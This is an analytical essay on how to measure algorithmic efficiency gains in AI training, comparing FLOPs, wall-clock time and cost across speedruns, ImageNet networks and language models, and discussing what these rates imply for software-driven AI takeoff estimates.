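The table shows how each kind of change affects FLOPs, wall-clock time and dollars. A kernel is the low-level program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a chip.

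| Change | FLOPs | Time | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training algorithm | fall | falls | fall |
| Lower number precision | same | falls | fall |
| Faster kernels | same | falls | fall |
| More chips in parallel | same | falls | same or higher |
| Better chips | same | falls | fall if speed rises more than price |
| Cheaper cloud rental | same | same | fall |

Numerical precision affects training time because a chip's peak rate differs by number format. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers takes the same number of operations but less time. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* adds that chips waiting for data from memory perform no extra FLOPs, although the developer still pays for them. Based on 16-bit speeds, it counts an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip as 3.2 hours on an A100 or 7.9 on a V100. Moving a job from a V100 to an H100 would therefore cut the time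 almost eightfold at equal utilisation, with no change to the training method.

### CIFAR-10 to 96%

The CIFAR-10 speedrun has published figures for both FLOPs and time, so the identities apply to it directly. The table compares standard ResNet-18 training with the speedrun method for 96% accuracy. One PFLOP is 10^15 operations.

| | Training compute | Time | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
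| Standard ResNet-18 | 32.3 PFLOPs | 7 min | 7.7 × 10^13 |
| Speedrun | 3.1 PFLOPs | 27.3 s | 11.4 × 10^13 |
| Improvement | 10.4× | 15.4× | 1.5× |

The speedrun needs 10.4 times fewer operations and performs them 1.5 times as fast, which together cut wall-clock time 15.4-fold. An A100 peaks at about 31 × 10^13 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so utilisation rises from roughly 25% to 36%. At a constant rental price, the cost also falls 15.4-fold. Measured in doublings, about 86% of the gain comes from the reduction in operations.

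The 1.5-fold throughput gain is the least certain of these numbers. Jordan gives the baseline time only as "7min", so rounding alone could put the gain anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6. The listing specifies an A100 for the speedrun but only implies one for the baseline. Jordan's paper also mentions a standard five-minute ResNet-18 run, without giving its accuracy. If the baseline took five minutes, the time would have fallen only 11-fold and the throughput gain would almost disappear.

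Throughput can also fall as a method improves. The 96% method in Jordan's 2024 paper used 7.2 PFLOPs and took 46.3 seconds. The current version, which filters the training data, needs 2.3 times fewer operations but is only 1.7 times as fast, so it performs fewer operations per second. Compiling the 94% method raised throughput without changing the FLOPs.

Wall-clock times can change even when the method doesn't. Jordan's repository now lists the 3.29-second method at 3.09 seconds, probably because of different software or a slightly different A100. The later record with the Muon optimizer took 2.59 seconds, so more than a quarter of the apparent 0.70-second improvement did not come from Muon.

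### What a FLOP count leaves out

The great advantage of FLOPs is that researchers can count them without considering the hardware, as *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out. They can compare AlexNet with a 2019 network without a working 2012 graphics chip. Counting FLOPs also avoids the timing loopholes found in the CIFAR-10 records. Gundlach expects this to matter more in the NanoGPT speedrun as runs get shorter and start-up and data loading take up a larger share of them.

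FLOPs have no universal definition, which is why two papers give FLOP counts for EfficientNet-b1 that differ by a factor of two. The counts also leave out memory access, communication between chips and utilisation, so a design can need few FLOPs and still run slowly.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared ImageNet networks on several measures of efficiency and found that the ranking depended on the measure. EfficientNets were among the best for accuracy at a given number of FLOPs. But on a V100 GPU they processed images more slowly than RegNets and Swin Transformers with similar FLOPs, and Swin Transformers gave the best accuracy at a given speed. EfficientNet's designers had used an automated search that optimised for FLOPs, which partly explains its strong result on that measure.

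Such gaps usually arise because a chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. Replacing one large operation with many small ones may save arithmetic but leave much of the chip idle. Dehghani and colleagues cite a technique that can remove 75% of a network's FLOPs by splitting a layer's weights into smaller pieces. The network may still run more slowly on a graphics chip whose software is tuned for larger operations. Depth has a similar effect because the chip must finish each layer before it can start the next. In one of their tests, a Transformer with 48 layers looked clearly more efficient than a wide, shallow one with about the same FLOPs, but its advantage disappeared when they measured speed.

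FLOPs are an imperfect measure of speed for the AlexNet series. MobileNet, both ShuffleNets and EfficientNet-b0 save arithmetic with separable or grouped convolutions, in which each filter processes only part of a layer's input. Dehghani and colleagues include these among the designs whose gains in speed are smaller than their savings in FLOPs.

EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold saving combines 22 times fewer epochs with 2.0 times less arithmetic per epoch. Running fewer epochs shortens training on any chip, because the same work is repeated fewer times. But if EfficientNet-b0 reached only half of AlexNet's utilisation, the reduction in arithmetic per epoch would save no time, and training time on fixed hardware would have fallen 22-fold. The halving time would then be about 19 months instead of 15. Lower utilisation could offset more of ShuffleNet's 21-fold saving, because a factor of 5.5 came from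 less arithmetic per epoch.

FLOPs are a much more reliable guide to running time within a single family of models. Dehghani and colleagues timed one Transformer that cuts images into patches of different sizes. Going from the smallest patches to the largest reduced FLOPs 84-fold and time per image 65-fold. The AlexNet series compares different families, so its FLOP ratios may be less reliable than this result suggests.

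### What time and money add

Wall-clock time includes gains that a FLOP count misses, and it is also how long a researcher has to wait. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a small example from the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5.5, working on its own, rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips and cut training time by about 0.4%. The change removed no arithmetic from the training itself, but the speedrun's maintainer thought it was the best of the AI-generated ideas.

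The main objection to wall-clock time is that a team can shorten it by using more machines, as DAWNBench entrants did. Speedruns prevent this by fixing the hardware, but the result then depends on how well a method suits that chip. Stanford DAWN found that ResNet-50 reached 45% utilisation on Google's TPU chips, compared with 31% for AmoebaNet, a network designed by automated search. The same number of operations would therefore take AmoebaNet about one and a half times as long.

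Dehghani and colleagues also object that, whatever the unit, it is unfair to claim one method nearly matches another with a fraction of the resources if nobody tuned the other method to use fewer. The ResNet-18 baseline in the CIFAR-10 example follows the training procedure that most studies use, and someone who tuned it for speed could probably close part of the gap. The 10.4- and 15.4-fold gains therefore measure progress over common practice.

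Dollars are the natural unit for a buyer, and they put different inputs on one scale. METR compares human researchers with AI agents in dollars because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. A comparison of working hours alone would have missed that expense.

The weakness of measuring in dollars is that the result also depends on the market for chips. Willison (2026) reproduces an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, using 32 TPU devices for 168 hours at $8 per device-hour. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with a model trained for three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

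Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how that total might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Higher throughput | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

These are rough guesses that Byrnes made to check a broader argument, and other splits would fit the total equally well. If they are about right, learning algorithms improved only 1.26-fold a year, or 1.7-fold with data included. A forecaster who used 2.5-fold as the growth in software efficiency would be counting gains from cheaper chips, which aren't available when the stock of hardware is fixed.

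### Two totals for GPT-2

The history of the NanoGPT speedrun, which trains a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. METR cites two estimates of total progress since the original 2019 training. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold improvement in wall-clock time on fixed hardware, and Gundlach estimates about a 75-fold improvement in cost. But both find that FLOP efficiency grew at nearly the same rate, about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

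The figure of 75 seems to come from Gundlach's analysis of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which cost up to about $50,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy replicated it in 2024 for $672, a 74-fold fall. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 11 to cheaper hardware, 3 to fewer FLOPs and the remaining 2.25 to better utilisation and other gains that a FLOP count doesn't measure.

The hardware factor is probably too high because it uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which the chip reaches only with 8-bit numbers or in a special mode that skips zeros. Its ordinary 16-bit peak is about half that, which would reduce the hardware factor to about 5.5 and double the remainder to 4.5. Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, so either split is consistent with the data.

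Part of the gap between 75 and 707 comes from the dates covered. Gundlach's cost comparison ends in 2024, when the speedrun was just beginning, so it omits nearly all of the roughly 30-fold fall in training time that followed. But it also includes the effect of cheaper chips, which a test on fixed hardware excludes. Without that effect, the 74-fold fall shrinks to between 7- and 14-fold.

The two analyses also seem to disagree about throughput. Growth of 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year compounds to 27- to 41-fold over seven years, so throughput on the same chips must have risen another 17- to 26-fold for Whitfill's total to reach 707-fold. METR mentions two contributors, 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, a kernel that computes a central step of the Transformer with less memory traffic. Gundlach's corresponding figure is only about 2.5-fold, which comes from multiplying 2.25-fold before 2024 by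 1.1-fold during the speedrun.

The treatment of number formats could explain most of this. On an H100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 15 times slower than 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's specialised circuits. If Whitfill's baseline is 2019-style code running in 32-bit on a modern chip, switching it to 16-bit counts as a large software gain. Gundlach compares chips by their peak rates in low-precision formats, so the same advance appears as cheaper hardware. Byrnes warns about this ambiguity because an analyst could count the gain twice, once in the software rate and once in the hardware rate.

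Gundlach's estimate of a 1.1-fold throughput gain over the speedrun years may be too low. Byrnes notes that upgrading PyTorch alone made one record 9% faster, which would account for nearly all of that gain. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists further speedups, including an output layer that uses 8-bit numbers. Either other changes lowered throughput, as happened in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, or the FLOP estimates, which Gundlach had AI models reconstruct for each record, are wrong.

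The agreement on 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year also depends on how one counts the years. The speedrun cut FLOPs about 28-fold in less than two years, or roughly 6-fold a year. Gundlach's rate comes from spreading that gain over the seven years since GPT-2.

In METR's classification of the records, techniques imported from existing papers and software contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work another 3.0-fold, and new inventions only 1.6-fold. Contestants were largely applying advances published over several years. Gundlach estimates that including better training data, which the speedrun's rules exclude, would raise the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

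### When the hardware is fixed

If the stock of chips stops growing while AI systems keep improving their own software, time and dollars are better measures than FLOPs. A faster kernel lets the same chips complete more training runs, even though each run uses the same number of FLOPs. If prices are also constant, the cost of a run is proportional to its time, so time and dollars are equivalent measures.

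Fixed hardware also removes a source of double counting that Byrnes describes. A laboratory running at 60% utilisation buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and later returns to 60%. The recovery looks like a 1.5-fold software gain, but it only restores what the new chips should have delivered, which was already counted as growth in compute. If the laboratory buys no chips, any rise in utilisation is a real gain.

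Such gains are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100% and numbers can't have fewer than one bit. The CIFAR-10 method for 96% accuracy already runs at about 36% of the A100's 16-bit peak, so better use of the chip in that format could make it at most 2.7 times faster, or about one and a half doublings. Byrnes guesses that this kind of work might yield a 20-fold gain on a hasty first version, but perhaps only 3-fold once the easy improvements have been made. Reductions in the number of FLOPs needed have no comparable known limit, though they can't continue forever either.

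The GPT-2 estimates show how the choice of measure could affect the returns parameter r. A 707-fold gain in time on fixed hardware over seven years gives a halving time of about 9 months, while FLOP efficiency growing 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year gives 16 to 18 months. If research effort doubled every 12 months, r would be about 1.35 in time on fixed hardware, which is above the threshold for acceleration, and about 0.7 in FLOPs, which is below it. But nearly half of the doublings behind the higher figure came from throughput, which can't keep growing at that rate.

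METR has used time on fixed hardware to study returns to research effort. It calculates that a 1% speedup on eight H100s takes about 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. The work needed for each 1% speedup stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies that β, the rate at which new ideas get harder to find, was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates of working time are also weak, and they leave out most of the earlier research that contestants drew on.

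Dehghani and colleagues recommend publishing every available efficiency measure. For a scenario with fixed hardware, the most useful pair is time on a named chip and FLOPs. Dividing the improvement in time by the improvement in FLOPs gives the gain in throughput, as in the CIFAR-10 example. A forecaster can then let throughput gains level off instead of extrapolating them along with the FLOP savings.

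## Whether savings at an old level carry over to the frontier

The AlexNet series and the speedruns measure compute savings at levels that earlier models had reached. A forecaster who uses one of these savings rates for the returns parameter assumes that the same methods save as much compute at the frontier.

Savings at an old performance level carry over to the frontier if a new method cuts training compute by the same factor at every scale. The saving is then the same at every performance threshold, and catch-up efficiency rises at the same rate as effective compute at the frontier.

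The two rates differ when the saving from a new method grows or shrinks with the size of the training run, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement. Let the old method's error be compute^(−0.1) and the new method's error be compute^(−0.125), in arbitrary units of compute. Reaching a given error then takes error^(−10) units with the old method and error^(−8) with the new one, so

saving = error^(−10) / error^(−8) = 1 / error²

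| Error | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9,500 | 1,500 | 6.25× |
| 20% | 9.8 million | 390,000 | 25× |
| 10% | 10 billion | 100 million | 100× |
| 5% | 10 trillion | 26 billion | 400× |

If the field took four years to move from the old method to the new one, the same discovery gives a halving time of 18 months at 40% error and 7 months at 10%.

The saving can also grow without any new discovery. A team that already has the new method can go from 10% error to 5% by using 256 times as much compute. Its saving relative to the old method then rises from 100-fold to 400-fold, so an analyst who measures progress against the old method will record two more doublings of efficiency.

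Some savings shrink with scale, such as those from the DAWNBench shortcuts that traded final accuracy for speed. A record at an old level may include these savings, which don't help at the frontier.

### Where the gains in language models came from

The best evidence on scale dependence comes from language models, which researchers score by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted an equation to more than 200 published results on two standard collections of text. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. That is a nearly 3-fold reduction each year, and about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

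Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind that number. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Saving from the newer version |
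|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | 1.17× |
| Method of encoding word order | 1.44× |
| Rescaling values before each layer's main step instead of after | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | 1.67× |

Measuring inventions one by one also exaggerates their combined effect. Multiplying the separate estimates for every component except the optimizer gives a predicted gain of 3.55-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues found only a 1.33-fold difference when they reverted those components together. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern design than it did in its own time, because the other parts no longer suit it.

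Compared with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, the tested changes reduced the compute needed only 7.9-fold at this scale, even with the Transformer included. Adding rough estimates from other papers for untested improvements, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained the Transformer and the LSTM at a range of sizes. They took a loss of 1.9 to be the unpredictable part of language. The loss above that floor fell as compute^(−0.093) for the Transformer and compute^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Because the exponents differed, the Transformer's compute saving grew with scale, as in the worked example. It was 7.9-fold at an easy loss threshold, 29-fold at a harder one, and about 77-fold for the largest budgets of 2017, according to the fitted curves. The older and newer Transformers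 had nearly equal exponents, so the small improvements between them saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

The other large change that depended on scale was a correction to Kaplan scaling, a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger network and more training text. The rule put most of the increase into the network, but a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the saving from this correction, which gives about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOPs, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24. This partly explains why the mistake lasted for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

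At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a large training run in 2023, the estimated savings multiply as follows:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total, measured in doublings. MIT FutureTech put the share at 91% in the first version of its study, which extrapolated to the larger compute budgets of 2025. At 10^16 FLOPs, total progress could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

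### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 10^17 FLOPs. The 352-fold figure depends on extending the LSTM's curve another five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope greatly changes the result over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

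A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Better data could account for some of the difference, but the study included no experiments on data.

The share due to scale-dependent changes is more robust than the total, since those two changes accounted for most of it in every sensitivity test. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found a weaker version of the same pattern in an independent study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, in which they trained small language models at two sizes. Techniques they expected to work at any scale gave a combined saving of up to 3.5-fold. Techniques they expected to need large scale made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. This trend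 was in the predicted direction, but the models were too small to show an actual benefit.

Scale dependence may be even stronger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They count mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token, as a constant 2-fold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the saving keeps growing with compute, though they disagree on its size. One puts it at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOPs, and the other at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOPs.

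### Progress that depends on growing budgets

If most of the measured saving comes from a few scale-dependent methods, the steady rate of progress in the historical record may owe more to spending than to a steady supply of ideas. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with growing compute budgets. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the same models show exponential progress or none.

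Forethought, a research organisation, uses numbers from the study's first version to estimate how efficiency would have grown if compute budgets had stayed constant. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOPs, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain still comes from the single switch to Transformers, so efficiency would grow even more slowly in a period without a discovery of that size.

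This is a serious objection to extrapolating the 8-month rate to a world where compute has stopped growing, but progress there wouldn't necessarily be slow. Forethought also argues that each increase in scale makes new methods worth finding. If compute stopped growing at a much higher level than today's, researchers might have many methods left to discover that give no benefit at present scales. The past record would then be a poor basis for predicting either fast or slow progress.

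Scale dependence also makes research harder on a small budget. A method that would cut compute 100-fold in a large run may look useless in a small test, and a laboratory that can't afford the larger test may discard it. Larger experiments make such methods easier to notice, because even a poorly tuned version beats a well-tuned alternative.

All of this evidence concerns pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress comes from later phases, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Forethought expects those gains to depend on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how the savings from these later phases change with compute.

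### The follower's advantage

Catch-up can also outpace the frontier because the second team to reach a level already knows that it is achievable and may know roughly how the first team got there. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information. Several laboratories also built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute.

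A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the strict form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer, which carry more information than a single correct label. Developers now use the word more loosely for training on text that a stronger model wrote.

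Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with smaller models distilled from it. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On AIME, a harder mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, but the same two distilled models scored only 55.5% and 28.9%. The apparent saving therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and it doubts that a distilled model a hundred times smaller could keep all of the original's skills.

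Distillation reduces the compute needed to match a level of performance only after some model has reached it. The usual count of training compute makes the saving look larger, because it includes the student's final run but not the teacher's. A developer who wants to surpass the best existing model has no stronger teacher to distill from, although synthetic data from current models may still help.

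### An estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year

The fastest published estimates of catch-up progress come from MIRI's analysis of language models released between 2023 and 2025. The analysis does not cover how much better methods contribute to new capabilities. The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), the author selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time.

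The median line showed a 16-fold fall in compute per year, a halving time of 2.9 months. A weighted average that favored the levels the author trusted most showed a 57-fold fall, rounded to 60, with a halving time of 2 months. The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out the level with the steepest line, one of nine with any weight, lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

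As a check, the author compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with 11 times less training compute, a rate of roughly 46-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and produced about seven times as much text on the index's tests, so part of the saving in training compute was offset by extra compute to run the model.

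In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching such a model with little compute is weak evidence of progress beyond an efficient one. The author reran the analysis without the two models and got 44-fold for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong, but still thought the method was unreliable because the slopes varied so widely.

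The critic also listed reasons why the estimate might be too high. Newer developers tune their models to popular tests, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models use less compute to train but more to run. The author accepted the first two as limitations but thought the third mattered less. The disagreement was smaller than it had looked. The critic considered 3-fold a year too low for catch-up, and the author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

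*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at a number between the two. Its main approach is to estimate, from three families of Llama models, how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and to attribute the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods.

| Estimate | Models | Yearly fall in compute | Treatment of later training and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
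| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | about 3× | Pre-training only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | up to 2025 | about 6× (range 1× to 50×) | Leaves out models known to be distilled |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | Includes both |

These estimates disagree less than their headline numbers appear to, because they measure different things. MIRI's author argues for including distilled models because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Including them is right for predicting how soon a capability will spread. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out because the teacher model's compute would obscure the relation between a model's own training run and its ability. That choice is better for studying what moves the frontier, though the exclusion is incomplete because developers often don't disclose distillation.

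The 6-fold estimate is also fragile. It is based on 12 Llama models, and the central figure ranges from 4-fold to 20-fold depending on which model family is used. The calculation assumes that better methods save the same multiple at every scale, because there was too little data to test this. Tracking the models with the most efficient methods, instead of the most capable models, gives an estimate of 9-fold.

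### Checking a forecast

MIRI's author used the 20-fold estimate to make a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOPs of training. The author predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, with an 80% interval of a factor of ten either way. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, a 13-fold reduction.

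Nobody can settle the forecast as written from the current scores, because the index has changed and a score of 65 is no longer comparable to a 65 in 2025. VentureBeat reports that a new version made the tests harder, which lowered the best models' scores from 73 to 50 or below. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again on 4 September, less than four weeks before the deadline.

Epoch AI's capabilities index allows a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists a score of 144 for that model, and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the same score for a model that Alibaba released in February 2026. The newer model uses about 3 billion adjustable values per token. By the rule of six operations per value per token, its training compute would match the central forecast if it trained on about 11 trillion tokens, and would fall outside the interval only if it trained on more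 than about 100 trillion. If it used as much training compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about as many values per token, the compute needed to score 144 fell roughly 5-fold in five months.

The outcome therefore probably fell within the forecast's interval, but confirming the central value would require a figure for the newer model's training compute. Small models have continued to catch up since then. Willison (2026) reports that in August an open model with 27 billion parameters scored within one point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion on the revised Artificial Analysis index. But size is only a loose guide to training compute, because a small model can be trained on far more text.

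### Borrowed ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun

The follower's advantage also appears when nobody can use distillation, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, which fixes the training data. METR classified all 77 speedrun records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut training time 31-fold. Measured in doublings, imported ideas account for more than half of that speedup and inventions for about a seventh.

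An imported idea can lower the record for a small model long after large laboratories have adopted it. A fast series of records may therefore show how quickly contestants apply old research to a neglected task, without any advance at the frontier. Inventions became more common as contestants used up the ideas they could import, accounting for only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones.

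One early record-setting method, the Muon optimizer, did carry over to the frontier. It first set a record on a model with 124 million parameters, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. Small-scale work can therefore produce methods that matter at much larger scales, but one success doesn't show how many of the other record-setting methods would transfer. METR warns that training a model this small may have little in common with training one with 100 billion parameters or more.

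AI systems have also begun to set records in such contests. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds no clear change since then in the slope of the NanoGPT or CIFAR-10 series, though it finds one in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

### What applies to image classification

The algebra applies to any field, but the rates for language models are specific to them. The networks in the AlexNet series are all convolutional, so the series includes nothing comparable to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They also all train on the same 1.28 million images, so the series can't include a correction like Chinchilla's. Researchers have applied mixture-of-experts to image classification, and one study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found a saving of slightly less than 2-fold.

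Distillation also matters less for the 16-month halving time. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks from ImageNet's labels, and OpenAI's rules for later entries excluded all other data, so stronger teacher models contributed little or nothing to the result. MIRI's much faster rate is therefore no reason to revise the estimate.

ImageNet results only weakly test whether savings depend on scale. Hernandez and Brown's halving times of 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months at ResNet-50's suggest a constant saving, but ResNet-50 took only about five times AlexNet's training compute. If image networks had the same gap in exponents as LSTMs and Transformers, the saving would grow only 1.6-fold over that range, too little to detect from a single pair of networks. The faster rates that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated for high thresholds don't help answer the question, because they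 come mostly from the accuracy ceiling in the fitted equation.

If image networks had the same gap in exponents, the saving would be about 30 times larger at CoCa's level of compute than at AlexNet's, which is 200,000 times lower. Nobody knows whether they do. To find out, researchers would have to train designs from 2012 and from 2019 or later at many sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did for language, using enough images that the data didn't limit the result.

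## Which measure a takeoff estimate should use

In the feedback model, A is the amount of research, in human-equivalent hours, that an AI system does per unit of compute. Training an image classifier with 44 times less compute does not in itself raise A, so anyone who puts an ImageNet rate into the law of motion needs a reason to expect A to grow at a similar rate. With a constant stock of chips, A can rise because the same AI researcher needs less compute to run, or because the chips can support a better researcher. These two kinds of growth should be estimated with different measures.

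### Running the same researcher more cheaply

If an AI system already does research as well as a person, and engineers halve the compute needed for an hour of its work, then A doubles by definition. The measure that matches this case is catch-up efficiency in inference (running a trained network). For image classification, this is how much the FLOPs needed to classify one image at a fixed accuracy fall over time.

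Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at inference efficiency. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy five years later with 18 times fewer FLOPs per image, a halving time of 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 after three and a half years with 10 times fewer, a halving time of 13 months. These halving times are close to the 16 and 17 months Hernandez and Brown found for training, although each inference figure comes from a single pair of networks. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the similarity to argue that a value of r based on training efficiency is a rough guide to r for inference efficiency.

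Savings in training compute are only loosely linked to savings in running compute. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less training compute than AlexNet, but 2.6 times as many FLOPs to classify an image. EfficientNet-b0 cut training compute 44-fold but running compute only 2-fold. Both networks saved training compute mainly by needing fewer passes through the training images, which doesn't reduce the compute needed to classify an image after training.

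The 18-fold figure also seems to describe a different ShuffleNet from the one in the training series. An 18-fold cut from AlexNet's 0.77 billion FLOPs per image leaves about 0.04 billion, but the ShuffleNet in the training series needs 0.14 billion. The 18-fold saving presumably came from a smaller version that took longer to train. The network that needed the least compute to run was therefore not the one that needed the least to train, and the similar halving times may be partly coincidence.

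There is also a theoretical reason to expect running efficiency to improve more slowly than training efficiency. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network and its training data should grow in equal proportion. If a better method lets a network Z times smaller do the same job, running it takes Z times less compute. Training it takes Z² times less, because the smaller network also needs Z times less data. Running efficiency would then double half as often as training efficiency. Eth and Davidson expect other techniques to make up the difference, such as distillation and quantisation (storing a network's numbers with fewer bits), which mainly improve running efficiency.

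The software record that best fits this meaning of A comes from chess. To measure Stockfish's efficiency, Erdil and colleagues converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. By their formula, a gain of about 99 Elo rating points counts as a doubling of efficiency. The engine does this computing while it plays, so the measure concerns the computing needed to run the engine. Their research input was the number of tests of proposed changes that the project ran each day. They estimate r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it is not clearly below 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than the vision estimate because the chess data are much richer. However, research on a chess engine may be a poor guide to AI research in general.

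### Training a better researcher on the same chips

A laboratory can also use an efficiency gain to improve ability while keeping its compute budget unchanged, which is fixed-budget progress. If it learns to train twice as efficiently, it can get a system that would previously have needed twice the compute. Eth and Davidson illustrate the two uses with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4, which was a more capable successor. They observe that developers are usually much more excited by releases like GPT-4.

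Because A is a quantity of research, a gain in ability has to be converted into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) counts an improvement as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling effective training compute equals about 1.7 of these doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought uses 2, so a twofold gain in training efficiency raises A fourfold. ImageNet accuracy can't be used to estimate this conversion, because image classifiers don't do research.

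The AlexNet series is an imperfect measure of progress on a fixed compute budget. It tracks the falling amount of compute needed to reach a set level of ability, whereas a laboratory with a constant stock of chips would use the same compute to reach greater ability. If compute savings grow with scale, the AlexNet rate understates the laboratory's progress. Frontier advance overstates that progress because it includes the effect of growing training budgets, which a constant stock of chips rules out.

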